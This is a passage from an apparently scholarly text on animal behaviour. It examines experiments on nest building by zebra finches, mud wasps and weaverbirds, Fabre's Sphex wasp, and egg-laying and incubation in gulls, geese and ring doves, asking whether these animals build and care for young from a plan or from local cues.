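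Eibl-Eibesfeldt also saw rats carry their own tails to the nest as though they were straw. Like the weaverbirds with their feathers, the rats could practise on parts of their own bodies, which makes it hard to deprive an animal of all material.

### What a young finch takes from its first home

Experimenters can also change a young animal's experience instead of removing it. Zebra finches suit this work because they breed readily in cages and mature at about three months.

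Sargent reared finches in nests of brown, green or red burlap, then gave 12 new pairs a choice of two colours for their first nest. Almost all preferred brown, whatever colour they had grown up in. Green strands made up 10 to 23 per cent of the nests of three pairs reared in brown, but 30 to 54 per cent of the nests of three pairs reared in green. Growing up in red had no similar effect.

The green effect looks overwhelming in Sargent's statistics, but he treated every strand as a separate choice, and a bird that likes green will pick it repeatedly. If we compare pairs instead, all three green-reared pairs favoured green more than the other three did. That would happen by chance one time in 20, so the effect is only suggestive. Perhaps for this reason, Breen and colleagues record no influence of colour in Sargent's experiment.

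Muth and Healy (2012), in *Zebra Finches build nests that do not resemble their natal nest*, also found no evidence that birds copy the nest they were raised in. They changed the colour of the nests in which pairs raised chicks, and the chicks did not prefer that colour when they first built. The sons' nests did not resemble their fathers' in structure, but a father's own nests did not resemble each other either, so there was no consistent family pattern to copy. Wild zebra finches build untidy domes in many kinds of places, so a species with neater nests might be a fairer test of Wallace's idea.

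The place where a finch grew up seems to matter more. Sargent offered nest sites inside the cage and in a darker wooden extension. All his finches liked a pair of wire cups inside the cage, but when the cups were missing, eight of ten pairs chose the location where they had been reared. Some young finches were nestlings in the extension, then moved with their parents to a nest in the cage just before they could fly. As adults they chose to build inside the cage. They had apparently learnt the location after leaving the nest rather than while in it, which fits Wallace's remark about young birds returning to look at their nests.

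When the finches had reason to favour both locations, three pairs built two nests each, and two of the females laid one egg in the inside nest and three in the outside one. A split clutch looks more like the result of attraction to both locations than of a single aim, although a bird with a good idea of a brood might also change her mind about where to raise it.

Early contact with building material also has an effect, but apparently only when an adult is present. Breen (2021) reports in *Animal culture research should include avian nest construction* that zebra finches build their first nest in the colour of material they had as juveniles if an adult was there at the time. Healy, Tello-Ramos and Hébert (2023) report in *Bird nest building* that the same early experience affects how quickly the finches build, again only if an adult was present. The adult was an unrelated male, so the effect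 does not depend on copying a parent. Perhaps young finches pay more attention to objects when an adult is near.

Guillette, Scott and Healy (2016), in *Social learning in nest-building birds*, tested whether adult beginners copy others. They first found out whether a male preferred pink or orange string. He and his mate then watched another pair across a 10-centimetre gap while the male of that pair added 50 pieces of the less-liked colour to a half-built nest. String of the preferred colour was tied to the wall of the same cage, so the watching birds saw both colours. The researchers then put up an opaque barrier and gave the beginner a nest cup and 25 pieces of each colour.

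Eight first-time builders watched a male they had lived with for nine months. All eight shifted towards his colour of string, and the typical beginner used only that colour for the first 25 pieces in his nest. Ten others watched a stranger, and as a group their colour preference did not change. Seven of the ten touched the stranger's colour first when the string arrived, but only three put it in the nest before their own favourite.

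The beginners who copied were using something they had seen earlier. They may have pictured a pink nest and set out to make one, or, just as likely, watching a companion may have made pink string more attractive. To test this, researchers could use a demonstrator that builds the outside of his nest in orange and lines it with pink. An observer that merely liked pink more would use it from the start, whereas one that had learnt what the nest should look like would save it for the lining.

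Finches can also learn from an empty nest. Calgary's Business' *How do zebra finches learn to build their nests?* describes a later experiment in which researchers showed first-time builders an empty nest in the colour they liked less. Half of the finches had earlier had a chance to learn what a nest is by watching other birds, and these finches used the empty nest's colour when they built. There was no movement to copy, so they must have taken the colour from the finished nest. This kind of learning could add to a template, but colour is only a small part of a nest.

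### What a failure to build can show

In these studies, the urge to gather material and work it with beak or paws usually appears without teaching. Hinde's canaries made building movements in a nest pan, weaverbirds tried to weave wings, and inexperienced rats heaped and patted. Experience has more effect on timing, control and choices such as colour and location, though how much varies with the species and the task. Three canaries built tidy cups almost at once, while the weaverbirds needed months to learn how to fasten strips. Scott's robins are an exception, unless something about their captivity explains their behaviour.

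If an animal reared without nests or materials fails to build, this does not show that a normal animal builds from a plan it has learnt. Suppose two weaverbirds are hand-reared without ever handling a strip of grass. One has inherited a template for a complete nest, and the other has only a set of local rules, such as "weave across any gap you can reach". In their first week with grass, both push strips through the mesh, let them spring back and finish with nothing. Three months later both can weave, and both build nests. An observer would record the same failure and recovery in each bird, although one had a plan from the start and the other never had one.

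Deprivation also removes more than the experimenter intends. A hand-reared animal may be badly fed, as the Colliases' chicks were until crickets supplemented their mealworms. It may be afraid of new objects or, like Riess's rats, have no settled place to build. Any of these could stop an animal from building, whether it normally relied on a plan or on local impulses.

A bird that handled its materials skilfully but put them together in the wrong shape would be better evidence of a missing plan. Lloyd Morgan repeats Charles Dixon's report of such a case among chaffinches that settlers released in New Zealand. They built hanging nests like those of a quite different family of birds, and Dixon thought they had no older birds to teach them and no nests of their own kind to copy. But chaffinches from England would probably have grown up in ordinary chaffinch nests, and those that built in New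 Zealand had unfamiliar plants to work with. Dixon's account is not enough to tell whether the nests were different because the birds had lost the usual design or because their materials had changed.

Success after deprivation is equally hard to interpret, because either inherited local rules or an inherited standard could have produced the isolated weaverbird's normal nests. Deprivation rearing is a good way to find out where the information behind a nest comes from, but an experimenter has to interfere with the nest while the bird is building to learn what form that information takes.

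## What builders do when the work is altered

If an experimenter breaks the top off a half-built nest and the builder replaces it, the repair is weak evidence that she has a standard for the whole nest. A builder that responds only to the spot in front of her would also replace the top, because a nest with its top broken off is much like one whose top she has not built yet. The simulated tower-builders would replace a lost ledge for the same reason.

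A better test alters the nest so that its overall shape is wrong but the builder's immediate surroundings are much as they would be at some stage of normal building. If local stimuli guide her, she should carry on from that stage, even if the finished nest is misshapen. If she has a standard for the whole nest, she should try to correct the shape. If she runs through a stored sequence without checking the results, she should ignore the change.

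### A funnel of mud

*An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp* (Smith, 1978) reports tests of this kind on an unidentified species of *Paralastor* that nested beside a farm dam in New South Wales. The female digs a hole about eight centimetres deep and lines it with mud. She then spends about a day building a mud funnel over the entrance, one pellet at a time. The funnel rises from the ground, bends over and ends in a bell that opens downwards. Its smooth inside seems to keep out parasitic wasps, which Smith often saw fall out as they tried to enter.

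Smith divided the building of the funnel into five stages:

1. The wasp builds a straight stem about 30 millimetres long.
2. She adds more mud to one side, so that the stem curves over, until its open end is tilted only about 20 degrees from the horizontal.
3. She splays the end into a flange about 20 millimetres across.
4. She widens the flange on the side nearest the stem, although three wasps left this stage out.
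5. She builds the sides of the bell downwards until it is about 18 millimetres deep.

Smith first broke 12 nearly finished funnels back to earlier stages while the wasps were away collecting mud. All 12 wasps rebuilt them. He repeated this seven times with one wasp, and she showed no sign of tiring.

Smith also took nearly complete funnels from other nests and fixed them over the nests of four wasps that had only just begun their own. Three accepted the new funnel and finished it. The fourth destroyed it and sealed her empty nest, probably because he had placed the funnel badly and it half blocked her entrance.

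These wasps could repeat or skip stages, so they were not following a fixed sequence of movements. But the results fit both of the other explanations, since a wasp with an inherited image of a funnel would also rebuild a broken one and accept a nearly finished one.

### Burying the stem

To find out what makes a wasp stop lengthening the stem, Smith measured four funnels, broke them off at the base and let the wasps rebuild to about 20 millimetres. He then spread 15 millimetres of muddy soil around each stem, which left about five millimetres showing. The wasps built another 20 millimetres, and he buried another 15. When he let the wasps finish, all four funnels stood within four millimetres of their original height above the ground.

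A wasp that normally made a 30-millimetre stem would have built about 60 millimetres in all, half of it now underground. She must therefore have been responding to the stem's height above the soil, rather than counting pellets or stopping after a certain amount of work.

The heights also differed between wasps. Smith chose four funnels, including the shortest and longest available, and broke each of them off twice. The wasps rebuilt them as follows:

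| Original height | First rebuilding | Second rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 26 mm | 23 mm |
| 30 mm | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| 32 mm | 36 mm | 32 mm |
| 44 mm | 42 mm | 43 mm |

Each wasp seems to have her own standard length, as a test-operate-test-exit loop requires. She need not remember this length, since she might use her own body as the measure, as some ants do. Smith did not compare the lengths of the stems with the sizes of the wasps, so his results don't show whether the wasps use memory or their bodies.

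The standard no longer had any effect once a wasp had begun the curve. At that stage, Smith buried four more stems by 15 to 30 millimetres. None of the wasps made up the lost height. They built the rest of the funnel where it would have gone if the soil had not risen, and the bell reached the ground before they could complete it.

All four wasps carried on without hesitation, which is strong evidence against a standard for the whole funnel. Correcting the funnel would have taken a lot of work, because a wasp would have had to take down part of the curve before lengthening the stem. But these wasps can demolish a funnel, and they always do so after sealing the nest.

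To find the trigger for the next change, Smith used three wasps that had just started the flange. He removed the flange, broke the funnel off at the base and reattached it at a different angle, so that its opening was roughly vertical. The wasps extended the curve until the opening was again about 20 degrees from the horizontal, then went back to building the flange. The angle of the opening therefore seems to trigger work on the bell. This explains why funnels on steep banks, which leave the ground almost horizontally, have much shorter curves than those on level ground.

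### False curves and misplaced holes

Smith next gave the wasps conflicting cues. When he cut 11 stems diagonally about halfway up, the responses were varied and hard to interpret. For five other wasps, he moistened the cut end and moulded it into a curve, so that the stem was too short but already bent. Three wasps treated the bend as the real curve and built unusually low funnels. The other two continued the stem in its new direction until it reached the usual length. Neither response restored the normal shape, and both are consistent with wasps attending to one feature at a time.

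Smith's best-known result came from making holes in the wasps' funnels. He removed pieces from the bells of four nearly finished funnels, and the wasps filled the gaps with strips of mud. He made holes in the necks of four others just after the wasps had completed the flange. Those wasps examined the damage with their antennae, held on to the outside of the rim with their hind legs and plugged the holes from inside.

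He then made the same kind of hole in four funnels whose bells were almost complete. By this stage a wasp holding on to the rim could reach the neck for only a few seconds, and the smooth bell gave her no foothold. Each of the four wasps eventually started a second funnel, which grew out of the hole in the first.

Smith proposed that the hole in the neck resembles the hole in the ground where every funnel begins. Once a wasp puts mud around the edge of the neck hole from the outside, she has started a stem, and the usual stages follow. A second funnel may be useful, since an open hole might let parasites in. But a wasp that understood this, or had an image of a normal funnel, would probably have done better to close the hole, since she was already adding mud to its edge.

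However, the wasps did not respond to the hole automatically. They went in and out of their nests and repeatedly examined the damage. One began to build after about ten minutes, another within 20 minutes, the third within seven hours and the last after 20 hours. Such long delays would be odd if the hole were an ordinary trigger for building a stem.

A fifth wasp had built an unusually narrow bell, so she could brace her legs against its sides, and she plugged the same kind of hole from inside. Whether a wasp repaired the hole or built a double funnel therefore depended on what she could reach. An observer who had seen only one of these outcomes could easily have misjudged the species.

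### Smith's version of the chain

Smith called the behaviour a stimulus-response chain, because finishing one stage provides the stimulus for the next, but his model also includes inspections. In it, a wasp returning with mud first checks for the stimulus that starts the next stage. If it is absent, she checks for the stimulus for her current stage, and continues that stage if she finds it. If she finds neither, she searches the nest for any of the five stimuli and resumes at the matching stage.

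The model explains why burying the stem had an effect only during the first stage. In the model, a wasp working on the curve checks its angle, and does not check the stem as long as the curve stimulates her to continue. The model also requires her to keep track of the stage she has reached, so she is not responding only to the nest. Smith had not seen the inspections in *Paralastor* but inferred them from what his wasps did. Researchers had seen inspections in other wasps.

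Smith was arguing against Thorpe, who had proposed that wasps, like long-tailed tits, compare the nest with an inherited image. Thorpe relied on earlier experiments, including some by William McDougall, in which mud wasps found and mended holes. Smith conceded that such repairs suggest an image, but he thought the double funnels in his own experiments conflicted with that idea. He suggested instead that particular kinds of damage trigger a separate repair behaviour.

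### The wasp that checked her burrow forty times

Philosophers and computer scientists know another wasp experiment better, and often cite it to show how mechanical insects are. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. A female *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and brings it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, comes back and pulls it inside. While one wasp was below, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She brought it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre moved the cricket 40 times, and she never pulled it straight in.

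Fabre also tested a colony some distance away. After two or three trials, a wasp there dragged the cricket directly into her burrow, and her neighbours eventually did the same. At a third site, the wasps never did this. He concluded that most of these wasps were inflexible.

The story became simpler as people repeated it. In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells compared the wasp's acts to a set of cog-wheels, but they also mentioned an American wasp that had escaped the loop. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge left out that wasp and Fabre's name, and compared the behaviour to a set of computer subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and computers, quoted Wooldridge and coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that seems intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story in his books and papers for 30 years.

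The replications that Keijzer collected gave mixed results. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days, and each time she took her grasshopper straight in after they had moved it about four to seven times. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends found that the caterpillar-hunting wasp *Ammophila adriaansei* repeated the visit up to 20 times, but she too eventually stopped going in first. Walter Teschner confirmed that figure in 1959 and found that a related species, *Ammophila sabulosa*, repeated the visit no more than three or four times.

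Jane Brockmann's 1985 study was the most systematic. She tested 31 wasps, placing the prey in 15 positions between two and eight centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, while ten pulled the prey straight in at some point. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five stopped.

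Many wasps repeat their visit to the burrow, but they don't usually do so endlessly. The visit may also be more useful than it looks, since Teschner saw some wasps turn round inside the burrow, which puts them in position to seize the prey. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can easily get stuck.

James's view explains the repetition well if prey at the entrance triggers an impulse to go in. But a wasp with a representation of the prey in the burrow could also repeat the routine, just as a pilot who has to leave the cockpit may restart the checklist on returning even though she knows where she is flying. A wasp that breaks the loop may still lack such a representation, because the impulse to go in might weaken with repetition while the impulse to drag the prey stays strong.

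Teschner saw a more suggestive case of possible foresight on a steep slope, where a wasp's caterpillar kept sliding away as the wasp turned round. Six times she failed to catch it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it back with her legs while she turned. She may have anticipated the slide, which would be foresight of what was about to happen. But she succeeded this way only once, so she may have found the method by chance.

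### The accuracy of the sting

Fabre thought instinct was inflexible but perfectly suited to natural conditions. His most famous example was how *Ammophila* wasps paralyse caterpillars, which have a nerve centre in each segment. In a passage Russell quotes, the psychologist James Drever says Fabre claimed that the wasp stings every centre unerringly. The wasp's larva would then have fresh food that could not move and injure it. The French philosopher Henri Bergson accepted this account and emphasised the wasp's supposed precision.

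In *On the Instincts and Habits of the Solitary Wasps*, Peckham and Peckham reported seeing *Ammophila urnaria* sting only three caterpillars during a summer in Wisconsin. The first wasp stung her caterpillar seven times near the two ends and left the middle alone. The second also stung seven times, but all in the first seven segments, and then briefly squeezed the caterpillar's neck with her jaws. The third stung a caterpillar that the Peckhams had put in front of her once and squeezed its neck for a long time. Fabre's counts also varied, with one wasp stinging at 12 points and another at nine.

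According to Drever's summary of the Peckhams' findings, the wasp sometimes fails to paralyse the caterpillar and sometimes kills it outright, and neither seems to harm the larva. The wasp's stinging is therefore not so accurate that we need an inner knowledge of anatomy to explain it, and selection could have favoured a method that was good enough.

The variation does not show that the wasps were judging how much stinging each caterpillar needed. The wasp that stung least did squeeze most, as we would expect if she continued until the caterpillar stopped resisting, but one case is not enough evidence.

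### Weaverbirds with parts missing

A male village weaverbird responded to damage in much the same way as the wasps. Collias and Collias altered nests in their aviary and reported the results in *An Experimental Study of the Mechanisms of Nest Building in a Weaverbird*. The male first weaves a ring and then stands on the bottom of it for nearly all the remaining work. He builds the egg chamber in front of him, then leans over backwards to build an antechamber that opens downwards.

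The Colliases cut various parts out of fresh nests, using at least five nests for each type of damage. The males promptly replaced nearly every part, regardless of when it was normally built. So a male that had built an egg chamber, for example, had not used up a fixed urge to build one.

The exception was the bottom of the ring. When the Colliases removed it, the male usually abandoned the nest, because the two sides spread apart and he could not stand there properly. In one nest, the bottom of the ring surrounded a twig. When they removed the strips but left the twig, the male stayed, because the twig still gave him a foothold.

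Turning a nest was more informative than cutting it. The Colliases rotated one backwards so that its entrance, which normally faces the ground, faced sideways. The male wove the edge down until the opening was horizontal again, but this made the shape of the nest worse by adding an extra hood that no normal nest has. The paper wasps whose nests Downing and Jeanne altered had likewise mostly continued building from what they found.

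A male usually adds a tube around the entrance after a female has accepted the nest, and he tends to stop when its rim is smooth. The Colliases kept threading loose strips into the rim of one male's tube, and he kept weaving them in until the tube was 30 centimetres long instead of the usual five to ten. Unlike the mud wasp with her stem, he apparently had no set length at which to stop.

Other changes made males build less. When the Colliases covered a hole in the roof with wire mesh, males wove less if the mesh was finer, as though they partly accepted the wire as their own weaving. A male also lines the roof with a ceiling of short, broad strips. After the Colliases sewed green cloth over part of a roof, the male put many strips under the rest but almost none beneath the cloth. The Colliases concluded that work on the ceiling slows or stops when the roof no longer lets light through.

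The Colliases thought that the egg chamber is rounded because the male keeps his feet in one place and pushes the strips out as far as his beak can reach. If so, his body sets the chamber's size, and he needs no template for its shape.

When the male weaverbird moves from weaving to the ceiling, he stops gathering long strips and starts tearing off short, broad ones, which he must do away from the nest. The Colliases inferred that he carries "a picture or 'set' in his brain" of the right material. If it is a picture, he represents something that is not in front of him, as Schneider's hamster may do on its way home. But he could also just be in a state that makes short strips attractive. In either case, he need not represent anything beyond the next strip.

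### Going back to a finished nest

Male weaverbirds in the field are less orderly than these experiments might suggest. Walsh, Hansell and colleagues (2013), in *Are elaborate bird nests built using simple rules?*, watched male southern masked weavers, which build several nests in a season. The males resumed work on apparently complete nests even after they had begun new ones. In their review, Breen and colleagues state the finding more strongly, saying that males do not complete one nest before they begin another.

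Walsh and his team considered two simple explanations for how a male finishes a nest. He might follow a stereotyped series of acts or respond to local cues from the nest, as in stigmergy. They concluded that neither explained their observations, and that learning and memory might therefore play a larger part than most researchers thought.

They have a good case against a fixed series that runs once from start to finish, but a weaker one against local cues. A nest that looks complete to a person may still prompt a weaverbird to build, because strips work loose and fresh green leaves fade. The Colliases often saw males tuck in loose ends and add green strips after the female had begun incubating, and a single dangling strip was enough to restart work on the entrance tube. A male with two nests in his territory could go back and forth between them as each provided a new stimulus.

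A template does not explain the male's return any better. If he had stopped because the nest matched his template, he would have had no reason to resume unless the nest had changed, and that change would also have given him a local cue. The observations count against the simplest rules that researchers have used for insects, but they are not evidence that he represents the nest.

### One male, many nests

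A male might build in different ways and still produce nests that match a standard. Researchers have looked for this by comparing several nests by the same male. According to the University of St Andrews' *Feathered friends are far from bird-brained*, individual males sometimes worked from right to left and sometimes from left to right, and dropped fewer blades of grass as they gained experience. Breen and colleagues report that most of the building behaviours in this work were not repeatable within males.

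The length, width and height of the nests also had low repeatability, which was statistically significant in southern masked weavers but not in village weavers. Repeatability is high when the differences between males are large compared with the differences among one male's own nests. If all the males shared nearly the same standard, they would differ little from each other, and repeatability could be low even if every nest was close to that standard. So the low figures make it unlikely that each male has his own distinct size, as each of Smith's mud wasps had her own length of stem, but they do not rule out a size common to the species.

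The males differ consistently in the texture of their weaving. Researchers matched nests to their builders by computer analysis of images, with up to about 82 per cent accuracy. The University of St Andrews' *Paper published* compares these signature patterns to human handwriting. The comparison is a good one, since people have a recognisable hand without trying to. A male that habitually pulled his strips tight or used narrow ones would leave a signature in every nest without needing a template of the pattern.

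### What a repair can show

Local stimuli explain the replacement of a missing end more easily than the repair of a hole, because no normal stage of a mud funnel has a hole in its neck. But the separate repair behaviour that Smith suggested need not be complicated. Rain and passing animals probably damage some funnels, and selection could have favoured wasps that fill any gap they can reach. Such a wasp would need to detect gaps but could fill them without an image of a funnel.

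A fault with no gap in it is a better test of whether a builder has a standard for the whole nest. Smith's moulded curve was smooth but in the wrong place, and none of the five wasps removed it. Even so, a builder with such a standard might leave a fault alone because it had lost the urge to mend it. The Colliases found that male weaverbirds readily repaired fresh nests but were far more likely to tear down an ageing nest than to repair it.

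A repair is good evidence that a builder has a standard for a feature when restoring that feature takes an unusual amount or kind of work. The height of the mud wasp's stem and the angle of her funnel's opening both meet this test. The weaverbird's entrance probably does too, since he brought it back to the horizontal from a position it would rarely be in. These standards could count as foresight of small parts of the product, but the misshapen results suggest that the builders do not combine them into a representation of the whole.

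How well a builder repairs her nest does not show whether she knows what it is for. In earlier work described by the Colliases, the ornithologist John Crook cut parts from the nests of another weaverbird, the red-billed quelea, mostly after the females had laid. Nearly all the birds soon abandoned the nests. A bird that expected chicks might mend a nest with eggs in it, but it might also sensibly leave if damage usually means that a predator has found the nest.

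## Incubating, feeding and caring for young

A nest changes mainly when the builder works on it, but eggs hatch and chicks grow through their own development. These changes should be enough to move a parent from sitting to feeding, even if it responds only to what is in front of it. A parent that has an idea of the brood to come might sometimes prepare for a later stage before anything in the nest prompts it.

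### Laying until there are enough eggs

Schneider thought that even the number of eggs a bird lays depends on what she sees. In a passage that James quotes, he wrote that hens and ducks lay more eggs if someone keeps removing the eggs, because an empty nest stimulates laying and a sufficient number of eggs stops it. A duck may lay twice as many eggs as she usually sits on. Schneider also argued that a bird has no purpose in mind when she sits on eggs, because wild ducks steal eggs from each other. But a duck that wanted ducklings might well steal eggs, so the thefts are at most evidence against her wanting descendants of her own.

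The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman collected more striking cases for a chapter in *Sex and internal secretions* (Young, 1961), a handbook on hormones. In one, a flicker, a kind of woodpecker, laid 72 eggs in 73 days while someone took an egg from her nest each day. Other species, such as pigeons and lapwings, do not replace missing eggs in this way.

A bird that replaces lost eggs until she has the usual number seems to have a standard for a full clutch. Lehrman describes experiments by Weidmann that tested this in black-headed gulls, which normally lay three eggs about two days apart:

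- When Weidmann removed the first egg as soon as it appeared, the gulls laid a fourth and finished with three.
- When he removed every egg, most gulls laid more than four, and some laid seven.
- When he left the first egg and removed the later ones, no gull laid more than three, although only one egg remained in the nest.

A gull that was aiming for three eggs should have kept laying in the last case. Weidmann suggested that sitting suppresses laying. These gulls start to sit when they have one egg, and about four days of sitting seems to be enough to stop them producing more. Autopsies of herring gulls support his suggestion. Gulls killed after laying one egg had a fourth and sometimes a fifth egg ripening inside them, but in gulls that had been sitting for two or three days, these extra eggs were degenerating. A gull can therefore end up with three eggs because of when she starts to sit,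 without any representation of three.

### The goose and the missing egg

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described the best-known act of parental care in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). When a sitting goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. The egg tends to slip sideways, so she moves her bill from side to side to keep it on course. If someone takes the egg away while she is rolling it, she still draws her head all the way back to the nest. Lorenz and Tinbergen distinguished this pull, which continues once it has started, from the steering, which depends on the egg.

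The pull looks like a short stored movement, and the goose can evidently finish it without the egg. But she might still have represented the egg in the nest when she started. A person who sits down just as someone removes the chair also completes the movement, even though they expected the chair to be there.

The goose's behaviour after a failure is more informative. If the egg rolls away from her, she returns to the nest, sees it lying outside and starts again. This fits a local impulse triggered by the sight of an egg, but it also fits a standard for where eggs should be, as long as she checks it by looking around rather than by feeling whether an egg has arrived.

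Lehtonen, Helanterä and colleagues (2023) point out in *The role of cognition in nesting* that some birds will also retrieve objects that look enough like eggs. This mistake shows that the bird recognises eggs only roughly, but the bird could still have a use in mind for them, just as a person who picks up a wax apple may intend to eat it.

### When the eggs hatch

Birds whose eggs never hatch keep sitting well past the normal hatching time. Lehrman's chapter in Young reports that herring gulls sat on infertile eggs for 56 to 75 days, instead of the usual 26 or 27, and that domestic hens sat for up to 44 days, more than twice the normal time. The presence of eggs evidently helps to keep a parent sitting, but a parent that expected chicks without knowing when they were due might also wait a long time before giving up.

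When gull chicks hatch, their parents at first treat them like eggs and try to push them under their bodies. The chicks crawl about anyway, and the parents' efforts to incubate quickly weaken. If the last egg is late, the parents may leave it too soon, and the chick may die while hatching. Once enough chicks have hatched, American coots often abandon their remaining eggs and brood the chicks in a separate nest.

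If a gull sat on her eggs in order to raise three chicks, she would have a reason to keep the last egg warm for a few more hours. She might also have a reason to put living chicks first, so losing the egg does not prove that she has no expectation of chicks. But the loss can be explained without such an expectation if chicks prompt different behaviour from eggs, and their calls and movements usually have the stronger effect when both are in the nest.

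Experimenters can also make parents start feeding early or continue late. Emlen put nestlings into red-wing nests where the females had only just begun to incubate, and the birds readily accepted and fed them. He also got parents to feed nestlings for about 17 days instead of 11 by replacing the growing young with younger ones. The timing of feeding therefore depended partly on what was in the nest. But the parent's own state also matters, since birds that were still building had ignored nestlings.

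In other species, the parent's state seems to matter more. Lashley found that sooty terns sitting on eggs less than two weeks old would not adopt chicks. Something in the terns apparently has to change before a chick will prompt them to care for it, but that change could be hormonal rather than a growing expectation of chicks.

### How ring doves move each other through the cycle

Lehrman's own experiments show how a parent's internal state and surroundings can affect each other. He studied ring doves, in which both sexes incubate the eggs and feed the young, called squabs. For the first few days, the parents feed the squabs crop milk, which consists of cells from the lining of the crop, a pouch in the throat.

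Lehrman began these experiments at Rutgers University in 1954, according to *Daniel S. Lehrman*, a memoir by his colleague Rosenblatt (1995). The year before, he had criticised Lorenz for treating many behaviours as innate and argued that researchers should study how these behaviours develop. Rosenblatt credits the dove research with first showing that one animal's behaviour can cause a hormonal response in another.

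Lehrman wanted to know what makes a dove ready to sit on eggs. He and his colleagues compared doves kept under different conditions:

- Doves kept alone with a nest and two eggs took no interest in the eggs for the whole six weeks of the test.
- Pairs spent seven days with a nest bowl and nesting material before the experimenters gave them eggs. All of them sat on the eggs immediately, although most of the pairs had not yet laid any of their own.
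- Pairs kept without a bowl or material mostly would not sit until they had spent a short time building.

A dove would therefore not sit on eggs until courtship and nest-building had prepared it, and these experiments suggest that this preparation works partly through hormones. A female's oviduct, the tube that carries her eggs, grew heavier within 48 hours of her joining a male. After six days, 95 per cent of females with a male and nesting material had ovulated, compared with 55 per cent of those with a male but no material. Nesting material had no effect on females without a male. Females would lay even after a male had courted them through a glass plate, so he did not have to touch them.

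Lehrman then tried to replace courtship and nest-building with a hormone. He kept doves alone and gave them progesterone, which is involved in ovulation, for seven days. When he put them in pairs with a nest and eggs, most sat on the eggs within 20 minutes.

Another hormone, prolactin, makes the crop grow and produce milk. The crops of Lehrman's progesterone-treated doves were no heavier than those of untreated birds that had not incubated, so prolactin probably had not caused the treated birds to sit. Instead, sitting seems to cause prolactin to rise. In domestic pigeons, the crop grows as long as a bird incubates, but shrinks if someone takes the bird away from the eggs. Even a male in the next cage will develop a crop if he can watch his mate sitting, but not if a partition blocks his view.

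Lehrman also put untreated doves alone with week-old squabs, and none tried to feed them. After injections of prolactin, 10 out of 12 did. Fewer doves fed the squabs if he had numbed the doves' crops, so he concluded that the feeling of a full crop helps to make a dove feed its young. He admitted that this could not be the whole explanation, because doves also regurgitate grain for older squabs when they have little or no crop milk left.

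The table sets out the main steps. Lehrman inferred some of the hormonal changes from the growth of the oviduct and crop.

| State of the pair | Stimulus | Act | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to breed, but the female's eggs are still small | A courting male | The pair court and choose a nest site | The female's oestrogen rises and her oviduct grows |
| Female's oestrogen is high | The mate, a nest site and loose material | The pair build | The female's progesterone rises, and she ovulates and lays |
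| Ready to sit | A nest with eggs | The birds take turns to sit | Prolactin rises and both crops fill with milk |
| Crops full | Newly hatched squabs | Both parents feed them | The squabs grow, while prolactin and crop milk decline |
| Little prolactin | Older squabs, which eventually leave | The parents feed them grain, then court again | The pair are ready for another clutch |

Each act helps to produce the state and the stimulus for the next one. This is close to James's view, but some of the results of an act can occur inside the bird or its mate, where an observer cannot see them. Lehrman (1964), in *The Reproductive Behavior of Ring Doves*, attributed the changes in activity to interactions between outside stimuli, hormones and the behaviour of each mate.

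The pair can go through the whole sequence although nothing in the table represents a later stage. A courting dove does not need to know about crop milk, because it will have the milk by the time there are squabs to feed. An experienced dove might also expect squabs, but the experiments give no reason to think it needs to.

*Experience and progesterone in ring dove incubation* (Michel, 1977) cites measurements suggesting that the male ring dove's progesterone does not change during courtship and incubation. He may depend more on the female's behaviour and the sight of the nest. In *Some Social and Hormonal Determinants of Nest-Building Behaviour in the Ring Dove*, Martinez-Vargas and Erickson (1973) observed that males seemed to gather material when the female was in the nest site.

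The birds' surroundings do not control everything either. When an experimenter kept giving pigeons newly hatched squabs, the pigeons did not produce crop milk for longer than usual, even though the new squabs needed it. This result concerns the limits of the pigeon's body rather than its foresight, because even a parent that understood what the squabs needed would be unable to make more milk.

### What an earlier nest changes

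James thought a hen's memory of her first chicks would encourage her to sit on her second nest. An early result with doves seemed to fit his idea. In 1960 Lehrman and Wortis reported that after a week of progesterone, doves that had bred before sat on eggs within a day of being put with them, but inexperienced doves of the same age did not.

Michel wanted to find out which part of the earlier experience mattered, so he divided 90 inexperienced pairs into six groups of 15 and stopped most of them at different points in their first breeding cycle. One group never began. The second courted for eight days without nesting material, and the third had eight days to build a nest. The fourth continued until the second egg, the fifth until 12 days after the first egg, and the last raised squabs until they were three weeks old.

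All the doves then lived alone for about five weeks and received progesterone during the last week. Michel put each one in a cage with an unfamiliar mate from the same group and a nest containing two eggs. If a memory of squabs made the difference, the doves that had raised squabs should have been much readier to sit on the eggs than the rest.

The important difference came much earlier in the cycle, at nest building. Pairs that had built a nest were significantly more likely to sit within an hour than those that had only courted or had no breeding experience. Pairs that had also laid, incubated or raised young went to the nest sooner, but Michel found no significant difference in how many sat or how soon they began sitting.

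The builders' own progesterone might have made their nervous systems more sensitive to the later injections. Michel and Moore (1985), in *Contribution of Nesting Experience to Progesterone-Induced Incubation in Ring Doves (Streptopelia risoria)*, tested this with another 60 pairs. They gave four groups of doves the same doses of progesterone on four consecutive days, while the birds were alone, with a mate, with a mate and nesting material, or with a mate and a finished nest. They coated the finished nests with shellac so the doves could settle in them but not rearrange them. Two more groups received plain oil, one alone and one with a mate.

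Five or six weeks later, after another course of progesterone, significantly more of the doves with nest experience sat within an hour. This was also true of doves that had used a shellacked nest, so they had not needed to practise building. Earlier progesterone without a nest did not have this effect. The difference was mainly in speed, because the groups no longer differed significantly after 24 hours.

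Spending four days in a nest that never held an egg can therefore make a dove readier to incubate. The dove cannot be relying on a memory of its own eggs hatching. The nest may have become more attractive, or the dove may have become more responsive to progesterone there.

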